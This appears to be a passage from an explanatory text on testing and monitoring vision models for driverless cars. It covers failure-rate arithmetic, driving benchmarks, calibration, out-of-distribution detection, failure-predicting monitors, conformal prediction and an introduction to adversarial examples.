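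In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared the error rates of image classifiers with the failure rates that safety standards allow. For aviation software, he put the least demanding level at about one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet it. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that accuracy requires classifying more than 100 million independent images without an error. The best classifiers at the time misclassified more than one in ten ImageNet photographs.

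This comparison is harsh because it counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole system. Lohn points out that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. He also quotes a military standard and an aviation standard that cast doubt on whether anyone can quantify software failure the way they can hardware failure.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to support a claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in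 autumn 2025, it would take a little over two and a half years.

Even then, a safe fleet could easily fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so testers can estimate their rate from far less driving, but a low rate of these crashes does not guarantee a low rate of fatal ones.

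#### Independence and software updates

The 3/n rule holds only if trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Three million video frames at 30 frames a second amount to only 28 hours of driving, much of it on the same few streets. Suppose a million images come from 1,000 drives, and the system either works or fails for the whole of each drive. The testers then have only 1,000 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% rather than 0.0003%. Even many miles driven in sunshine are also weak evidence of how the system will perform in snow.

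The rule also assumes that the system does not change. An update changes the weights or the code, and the new version could fail where the old one did not, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. On the strictest view, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero after each update. A company that drives eight million miles between updates could then never show that its fatality rate is below about 34 times the human rate.

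Miles driven before a small change still count for something, since most of the system's behaviour stays the same. A company can run the new version on old recordings and look for differences in what it detects. But the recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. The formula can't determine how much the old miles still count, so that remains a judgement about the update.

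### Mining fleet recordings

Instead of waiting for rare events to accumulate in a random sample, a company can search its recordings for them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo built a public dataset of 4,021 unusual driving scenes, each 20 seconds long:

1. Software labels the recordings with the positions and predicted movements of other road users and the layout of the road.
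2. Rules select scenes that fit a list of categories, such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or a vehicle cutting in. Google's Gemini model also searches for particular unusual objects.
3. People review the selected scenes and keep about 30% of them.

In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic steps kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human review would reduce this to about 0.03%.

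Mining saves a lot of time, but it finds only situations that somebody has thought to describe. The rules also rely on automatic labels, so an object the labelling software misses may not trigger any rule. And 0.03% is not especially rare, since it is about one mile in 3,100, and a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would drive about three such miles. Fatal crashes are many thousands of times rarer, and a fleet may have no recording of the situations that will cause them.

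### Simulated and generated scenes

A simulator can produce situations that no car has recorded, as often as testers want. In a simulator that works like a video game, a designer can place a child behind a parked van and vary the light and the child's speed, and the program generates exact labels automatically. However, the images differ from real ones in texture, lighting and noise, which introduces another covariate shift. A model may fail to detect a simulated child because of how the program draws children, or it may detect the simulated child but miss a real one.

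Xia and colleagues measured a related gap between two kinds of real images. One version of their model had an average error of 9 cm on street-walking videos and 95 cm on data from other real-world navigation datasets, with different cameras and movements. Further training on some of that data reduced the larger error to 21 cm. The images also change when a model moves from a simulator to the road, so developers will probably need real data then too.

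Newer simulators reconstruct streets from recordings of real drives, which makes the images more realistic. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, used one called Alpasim to test Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5, which writes brief reasoning before it plans a path. They added a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the path. Researchers call this a closed-loop test because the simulator draws new camera images as the car moves, so the car's actions change what the model sees next.

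The original model completed 252 of 300 ten-second scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, and the modified model completed 262. With one run per scene, chance could account for much of that difference. The modified model still failed in 38 scenes, though flaws in the reconstructed images may have caused some of those failures. Reconstruction also starts from a recorded drive, so it is less useful for situations that nobody has encountered.

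### Searching for subgroups with high error

Testers can also use image generators to look for weaknesses in a classifier. ICCV Daily (2023), a conference magazine, describes PromptAttack, a method presented by Jan Hendrik Metzen. Testers list the features that matter under the intended operating conditions, such as the type of vehicle, its size and colour, the viewing angle and the background. They turn combinations of these features into written descriptions, use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from each description, and run the classifier on the pictures. If the classifier makes many errors on the pictures from one description, it may have a systematic weakness for that combination of features.

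One such description was "rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, labelled 25% of these pictures as snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, got 99% right. VGG16 had probably learned a shortcut, associating snow and the colour orange with snowploughs. An ordinary test set might contain no orange minivans in snow, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

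The number of feature combinations grows quickly. Five features with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, so testers usually try a smaller selection in which every pair of values from different features appears at least once. A large search will also produce false discoveries. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% on every subgroup, and testers draw 20 pictures for each of 10,000 subgroups. About 26 subgroups will show an error rate of 25% or more by chance. Testers can check whether an apparent weakness is real by testing the classifier on new pictures of that subgroup.

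Image generators also sometimes draw the wrong thing. If the description asks for a minivan but the generator draws a snowplough, the test counts the correct answer, "snowplough", as an error. Thousands of pictures are too many to check by hand, so Metzen adjusted the descriptions and used other classifiers to check the images. Real photographs of a few suspect subgroups would be stronger evidence.

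A subgroup search can reduce the testing that the 3/n rule requires. If orange minivans in snow make up one image in ten million, and the model gets 25% of them wrong, they cause one error per 40 million images. Testers can estimate how common these minivans are and how often the model gets them wrong separately, without collecting 40 million images. But this gives failure rates only for the subgroups on their list.

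### How current driving models score on rare scenes

Waymo's dataset has become a standard test for models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. For each scene, reviewers choose three possible five-second paths and rate them from 0 to 10. Reviewers start each path at 10 and subtract two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must score 6 or more.

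The test then compares the model's planned position with each rated path after three seconds and after five:

$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

Here *s* is the path's rating and *d* is the model's distance from the path divided by the distance allowed. At about 25 mph or faster, the distance allowed after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A plan 0.8 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores 10, and one 1.2 metres to the side scores 6.3. The model's final score is its best across the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

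*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. By January 2026, another model, RAP, had overtaken it with 8.04, according to a leaderboard in *FROST-Drive* (2026). In October 2026, Seo and Joa reported 8.14, compared with 8.08 for the best earlier published method. These gains are small, and there may be little room left on this measure, because on the validation scenes Waymo's recorded drives scored 8.13 and an early version of Poutine scored 8.12.

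These scores do not show that the models drive safely. A model that scores 9 on four scenes out of five and plans a completely wrong path on the fifth still averages 8. A path with one safety violation can also be rated 8. The test is open-loop, which means the model plans from a recording and its plan does not affect what happens next. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic simulation would have taken too much computing power. The hidden test has 1,505 scenes, so even a model with no failures on it could plausibly fail on up to 0.2% of such scenes.

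Results by category are more informative. All five models compared by Tang, You and colleagues (2026) in *HERMES* scored lowest on "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected by hand because they were challenging. Their own model scored 8.14 on manoeuvres on single-lane roads but 6.44 on Spotlight scenes. They describe its overall score of 7.39 as the best, but they compared it with only four other models, and several published methods score higher.

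A newer benchmark leaves more room for improvement. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 scenes over two years, including accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They scored planned paths against several reference manoeuvres. Most models averaged between 3 and 5, the range that corresponds to ignoring the driving instruction or choosing the wrong speed. The best, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06, with a median of 3.5. Older driving models that do not write out their reasoning averaged between 2.7 and 3.5. The scores are only a rough guide to driving ability, since their correlation with results in a closed-loop simulator was 0.59.

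Neither benchmark directly shows whether a bad plan came from a missed object or from a poor decision about an object the model had detected. Wagner and colleagues argue that decision-making rather than perception has long been the bottleneck in rare situations. They compared the actions in each model's written reasoning with the path it planned. Depending on the model, the two disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes, and the written actions usually scored higher. This suggests that the models had often extracted enough from the images to choose a better path. The comparison is less informative about scenes where the written reasoning was also wrong, and a failure of perception remains a likely cause in those scenes.

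## Can a vision model tell when it should not be trusted?

Nobody can test a vision model in every situation where it will be used, so a safe system also needs to detect during use when the model's answer may be wrong. It can then hand the decision to a person, use another sensor or slow down. The signal that takes the least extra computation is the confidence score the model already produces with each answer. Engineers can also compute a separate score for how unfamiliar an image is, or train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes.

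### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To check this, testers sort a model's answers on *n* labelled images into *M* bins by confidence, then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin *B*:

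$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 54 (90%) are correct. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70 and 24 (60%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

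A model can have a low ECE and still not be useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated if it predicts the overall class frequencies for every image. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a model that gives every scan a 1% chance of showing one is calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients to examine.

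Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the accurate networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller network of an older design. This is probably because a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

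They also proposed a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence. With *T* = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of pedestrian drops from 0.844 to 0.629. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held back from training, which takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

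### Calibration when the images change

Temperature scaling fits one number, *T*, to one set of images. Suppose that after scaling, a model's average confidence and accuracy are both 80% in clear weather. In fog, its accuracy drops to 50% but its average confidence drops only to 65%. A higher *T* would correct its confidence in fog but make it underconfident in clear weather, and developers would need labelled foggy images to choose that value.

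Ovadia and colleagues measured this effect with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, using 16 types of corruption at five strengths each. They compared temperature scaling with two methods that average several predictions. Dropout runs one network many times, switching off different random parts each time. The ensemble combined ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The table gives the ECE across the 80 combinations of corruption and strength.

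| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less than on clean images. Ensembles did best because their members tend to disagree about images unlike those in the training set. If three networks each give a probability of 0.9 to a different one of three classes, the average for each class is only about 0.33. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, making a single network wider did not have the same benefit, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. Five networks gave most of the improvement, but they need five times the computation of one, which is a serious problem in a car.

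These results are from 2019. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared later families of models and found that several, especially ones that do not use convolutions, were well calibrated and lost less of their calibration under shift. Making networks larger therefore doesn't inevitably make them overconfident. But an engineer still can't infer from good average calibration how a particular model will behave with a new camera.

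The problem also occurs in robots that steer directly from camera images. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a system that predicts the next camera frames and estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe. Small prediction errors accumulate, so the predicted images gradually become unlike the training images, and the safety estimates can lose their calibration even if the surroundings stay the same.

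### Scores for unfamiliar images

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, which is a natural test when the correct label is one the model can output. Under semantic shift, none of the model's labels is correct, so the system should flag the image instead of answering. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score each image and flag those that fall below a threshold, which developers often set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

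The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the model's highest class probability:

$$s(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The highest softmax probability can serve as a confidence score, and it needs no extra training and almost no computation. For an image with logits 3, 1 and 0, the score is 0.844. The idea is that an unfamiliar object will match none of the classes well, which should spread the probabilities more evenly and lower the score.

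Softmax discards some information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 also give a maximum probability of 0.844, although every class has a much higher raw score. The energy score, which researchers introduced in 2020, keeps this information:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Energy is the negative of this score, so a familiar image should have low energy. The score is 3.17 for the logits 3, 1 and 0, and 13.17 for the logits 13, 11 and 10. If familiar images usually score about 13, a detector can flag the image that scores 3.17 even though its softmax probability looks normal.

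The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead of the logits. From the training images, developers compute the average feature vector μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here *f(x)* is the image's feature vector, and the matrix Σ makes the distance relative to how much the features normally vary. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 unit and another, independently, by 10. An image 10 units from the average on the first feature alone has a squared distance of 100, while the same deviation on the second alone gives a squared distance of 1.

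An image can be unfamiliar to the model and still be one the system is supposed to handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Chinese signs are outside its declared operating conditions, and checking the car's location would rule out Chinese roads. But the model may also have learned little about a rare European sign from a handful of training images. That sign is within the operating conditions, so only a monitor on the model itself could flag it.

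### Adding outliers, more networks or written descriptions

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a second collection of images that belong to none of its classes. For these images, the loss rewards equal probabilities for every class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

Here *f* is the whole classifier, ℓ is the usual training loss, *u* gives each class the same probability, and α sets the weight given to the outliers. If a street classifier trains with pictures of furniture and food as outliers, it should learn to assign each of its three classes a probability of about 0.33 when shown a chair, and perhaps also when shown a horse.

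Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested outlier exposure on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the trained classes under changed conditions (covariate shift). This is a poor trade for a car that will meet familiar objects in bad light more often than unfamiliar objects.

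A similar approach gives the classifier an extra output for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Ensembles can also flag unfamiliar images, since their members may disagree about them. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and trucks, every network would learn nearly the same boundary between them, and all of them might confidently label a dog "cat". In their experiment with a related method, more training data made the detection of new classes worse. Real training sets are finite, so ensembles still have the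 benefit that Ovadia and colleagues measured, but agreement between networks is weak evidence that an object is familiar.

Detectors can also use CLIP-type encoders, which match images to written descriptions. The detector measures how similar the image is to a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cyclist". It then converts these similarities into probabilities with a softmax and flags the image if no description clearly matches. Adding a class requires only another line of text. Some versions also include descriptions of things outside the task, so a picture of a horse may match "a photo of a horse" better than any description of a street class.

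This helps because the encoder has learned about horses from web captions, even if the street classifier has no horse class. It works less well for objects that are rare on the web or that nobody described. Test results may be too optimistic if the encoder's training data contained the objects that the test treats as new. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect in ordinary classifiers, where detection improved sharply if the model had previously trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" test images came.

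### Which detector works best?

Papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection often use different networks and test images, so their results are hard to compare. OpenOOD, a benchmark released in 2022 and extended in 2023, tests dozens of methods under the same conditions. It separates unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes (near OOD) from those that look very different (far OOD). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other everyday objects are near OOD and handwritten digits are far OOD.

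No method performed best on every dataset, and near-OOD images were harder to detect. The 2023 version added a test in which familiar objects also appear in altered styles or with image damage. For example, the detector should accept a blurred photograph of a cat but reject a sharp one of an unknown animal. Many methods did noticeably worse on this test because they reacted to the changes in style or image quality as well as to unfamiliar objects.

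A developer should therefore choose a detector by testing it on unfamiliar objects and harmless changes from the setting where it will be used. A ranking based on handwritten digits is a poor guide to how well detectors will work on a street camera. Li and colleagues note that maximum softmax probability, a simple method, still performs close to the best methods even on the more careful benchmarks.

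### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the main problem with OOD detectors, which is that they don't directly measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Maximum softmax probability and energy indicate whether the model can easily choose between its classes, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so nothing in training ensures that these scores indicate which distribution an image came from.

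A clear example is a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy on these classes. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. Fur or four legs would be enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network never had to learn how a cat differs from a dog. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

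They then looked for the best result that any score based on the features could achieve. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a separate linear classifier on examples labelled familiar or unfamiliar, which no real detector has, and tested it on new images. On the harder datasets, even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups. With the largest encoder they tried, a version of DINOv2, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The result is still good evidence that some of the necessary information is absent from the features or hard to extract.

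The ordinary Mahalanobis score did worse than this classifier, partly because it included features that were irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues used the true labels to keep only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped to detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right ones without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will turn up.

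Confidence-based scores have two weaknesses. A model can have low confidence on a familiar image because the image is ambiguous, for example if it shows both a desk and a keyboard and the model must choose one label. On ImageNet photographs with several reasonable labels, these scores distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model can also have high confidence on an unfamiliar image. ImageNet models were about as confident on close-ups of striped patterns as on ordinary test photographs, so the scores detected the stripes no better than chance.

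Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Larger models did better, but on a set of ImageNet-like photographs from new classes, the largest DINOv2 model still accepted 56%, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50.

A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, might seem more suitable. Li and colleagues explain why it may not be. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of pictures from 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A separate detector might need to flag only other animals. A model that learns how common each breed is will treat a picture as typical or rare according to details that don't matter for this purpose. To decide whether an image is more likely to be new, the detector also needs some idea of what new images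 look like:

$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{new})\,P(\text{new})}{P(x \mid \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar})}$$

Training images provide information only about P(x given familiar), the probability of an image x among familiar images. The developer must supply the rest by choosing outliers, writing descriptions or making assumptions about what may appear.

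This argument is convincing as a case against guarantees, but the scores can still be useful. A detector that catches a third of unfamiliar objects may be worth having if its false alarms do little harm. A harder objection to the argument is that a safety monitor may not need to identify an image's origin.

### Predicting mistakes instead

A car's monitor should raise an alarm if the object detector has missed a pedestrian, whether the scene is new or ordinary, but it can ignore an unknown object on a distant roof. When a classifier is shown an object outside its classes, every answer it can give is wrong, so detecting that the object is new also detects the error. This often doesn't work for an object detector, because one image can contain a harmless new object and a familiar person whom the detector has missed.

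In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that predicts whether an object detector has missed a person in an image. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on photographs from the COCO dataset and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They trained a small network to predict this label from the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general image encoder trained without labels. The network turns each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. It is trained to make this angle smaller for safe images and larger for unsafe ones. The detector and the encoder stay unchanged.

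The monitor rejects images in which it predicts that the detector has missed someone, but it does not find the missed people. The researchers measured how many of the people in the remaining images the detector had found. They set the monitor's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary COCO images and kept it unchanged for six sets of other images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather.

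| Monitor | COCO photographs | Bad weather | Average of the six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Failure predictor using DINO features only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Failure predictor using both sets of features | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On COCO, the full monitor cut the share of people missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. The OOD methods that Zimmermann and colleagues adapted for comparison barely helped. Their AUROC for telling safe images from unsafe ones was 0.525 to 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. This supports the view that many of a detector's failures occur on familiar-looking images, which novelty scores will not flag.

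The comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on examples of failure and the out-of-distribution (OOD) methods were not. A simpler predictor trained on the same labels and both sets of features is a fairer comparison, and it reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the labels and the combined features, and little from measuring an angle.

The advantage was much smaller when the images changed. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new visual styles as well, but its results show an average of 34.2%. On sketches and handmade objects, some of the OOD methods did better than the new monitor. A failure predictor partly avoids the objection of Li and colleagues because it is trained on past failures, the outcome that matters, but it can still be unreliable in conditions that its training data did not include.

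The 84.5% is also less reassuring than it looks, because an image counts as unsafe if even one person is missed. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds everyone in 90% of images with one person but in only 12% of images with 20. A good monitor will therefore reject many crowded images. In a car, it might reject images at busy crossings, where the most people are at risk. The monitor also has to run a second large network alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave speed to future work.

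### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. Under certain conditions, it guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled images that the model did not train on.
2. Give each image a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label.
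3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off *q*, and α is the accepted error rate.
4. For a new image, include every label for which 1 − *p* is no higher than *q*.

With 999 images and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 900th score. If that score is 0.92, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.08. For the street photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, so a car could plan for both.

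If *C(x)* is the set for image *x* and *y* is the correct label, the guarantee is:

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

This holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets. The reason is that if the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 900. In that case, the set contains the correct label.

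The argument requires the 1,000 images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. If the new image comes from a foggy evening and the others from clear days, its score will probably be among the highest, and the guarantee no longer applies. If 30% of such evening images score above the old cut-off, the sets contain the correct label for only 70% of them. If the object belongs to none of the model's classes, no set can contain its correct label.

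Even without any shift, the guarantee applies to the average over all images, not to each kind of image. Suppose 5% of images were taken at night, and the sets contain the correct label for 92.1% of day images and 50% of night images. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds despite the poor protection at night. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for night images, but they need enough labelled ones and must know in advance that the distinction matters.

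Mao and colleagues use conformal calibration to put statistical bounds on their predictions of whether a robot will stay safe. They also adapt the model that judges safety to shifted images, without using labels, and report substantially fewer false positives under shift in simulated tasks and tests with small camera-driven cars. Adaptation can reduce the harm that shifted images do to the predictions, but it does not restore the exchangeability that the bounds depend on. Without labels from the new conditions, nobody can check how far the bounds still hold.

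### The cost of refusing to answer

Confidence scores and alarms affect safety only if the system acts on them. The simplest action is to abstain, by withholding the answer and passing the case to someone or something else. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer and of a refusal. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the system should abstain when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of abstaining:

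$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1,000 in harm and treatment, and a specialist's review costs 20. The model should then answer only when its confidence is at least 0.98. This threshold is right only if the model is well calibrated. If answers with a confidence of 0.98 are correct only 90% of the time at a new clinic, each answer has an expected cost of 100, five times the cost of the review.

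Abstaining also makes a model look more accurate, because it removes difficult cases from the count. A model that abstains on 30% of images and gets 1% of the rest wrong may be less useful than one that abstains on 5% and gets 2% of the rest wrong. Developers should report how often a model abstains alongside its error rate. They should also break abstentions down by group, since the patients whose images are hardest to read may be the ones who would find it hardest to attend another appointment, as in the Thai eye clinics. A moving car also needs a safe fallback, because it can't simply do nothing when its model abstains.

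### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are often the largest cost of a monitor. Suppose a camera processes 10 frames a second and an OOD detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar frames. That is one false alarm every two seconds, or 30 a minute. If one frame in 10,000 shows something truly novel and the detector catches 95% of those, an hour of driving gives:

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
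| Novel | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Familiar | 35,996 | 1,800 |

Only 3.4 of about 1,803 alarms, or 0.2%, are real. A driver who received these warnings would soon ignore them, and a car that braked at each one would be dangerous.

The assumed 95% detection rate is also optimistic. In tests by Li and colleagues, maximum softmax probability caught only about a third of unfamiliar images at the same 5% false-alarm rate. At that detection rate, the detector would catch about one novel frame an hour, and fewer than 0.1% of its alarms would be real.

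The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real while still catching 95% of novel frames. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more novel objects. The system could wait for several flagged frames in a row, but false alarms, like missed pedestrians, tend to persist from one frame to the next. Waiting for five frames also takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

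Because of this persistence, there are fewer interruptions than flagged frames. If false alarms come in runs of 30 frames, 1,800 flagged frames amount to 60 interruptions an hour. That is still too many for a human supervisor, at one a minute, but software could respond to some of them by slowing down slightly or giving more weight to another sensor.

Predicting mistakes can produce a better ratio of real to false alarms than detecting novel objects, because mistakes are more common. Suppose a detector misses a person in 2% of frames, and a monitor catches 70% of those frames but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 22% of its alarms would be real. The ratio gets worse as the detector improves. If the detector missed a person in only one frame in 10,000, about 0.1% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so a monitor that is useful with a mediocre detector may be a nuisance with a very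 good one.

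## How can an attacker make a vision model fail?

Fog, rare vehicles and misleading backgrounds cause errors by accident, but an attacker searches for images that cause them. A mistake that would occur once in a billion ordinary images can therefore occur every time. Confidence scores offer little protection, because the attacker can search for images on which the model is confidently wrong.

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model: what the attacker knows, what they can change, and what error they want. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send the model images and read its outputs. The attacker may be able to change every pixel slightly, put a sticker on a road sign, or tamper with some of the training images. A model that resists one of these attacks may have no resistance to the others.

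### Tiny changes that add up

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make an image classifier misclassify it. The paper called these altered images adversarial examples. The same image often fooled a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one network's weights.

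A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model separates two classes by multiplying each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by a weight and adding up the results. The values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.001, and the attacker may change each value by at most 4/255, or four brightness steps out of 255. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total is:

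$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

A score of 1.5 for the correct class would fall to about −0.9, lowering the probability from 0.82 to 0.30, because the small effects of a great many pixels add up.

Random changes of the same size would hardly affect this model. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and each value moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.006, roughly 400 times less than under the attack. A model can therefore be very reliable under camera noise and still be easy to attack.

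### Why are networks so sensitive?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that real networks behave enough like the linear model for the same sum to explain their failures. Networks consist largely of weighted sums, and the functions between those sums are often straight lines over most of their range. This explains why tiny changes are enough, but it explains less clearly why separately trained networks have the same weakness.

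Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. An ordinary network learns these "non-robust features" because they lower its training loss, and an attacker can alter them without changing what a person sees.

Their main experiment tested this. They altered images until a network gave the wrong label, for example "cat" for a picture that still looked like a dog to people. They then trained a new network on only these images, with the wrong labels. The new network still classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes. Separate networks would learn the same patterns from similar data, which explains why one altered image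 can fool several of them.

The two accounts are compatible, since a model can learn weights that respond to faint patterns, and the linear sum can make those patterns easy to exploit. But they suggest different remedies. If excessive linearity were the whole problem, a better network design might fix it without reducing accuracy. A model that ignores the fragile patterns, however, should lose some accuracy on unaltered images if those patterns help with classification.

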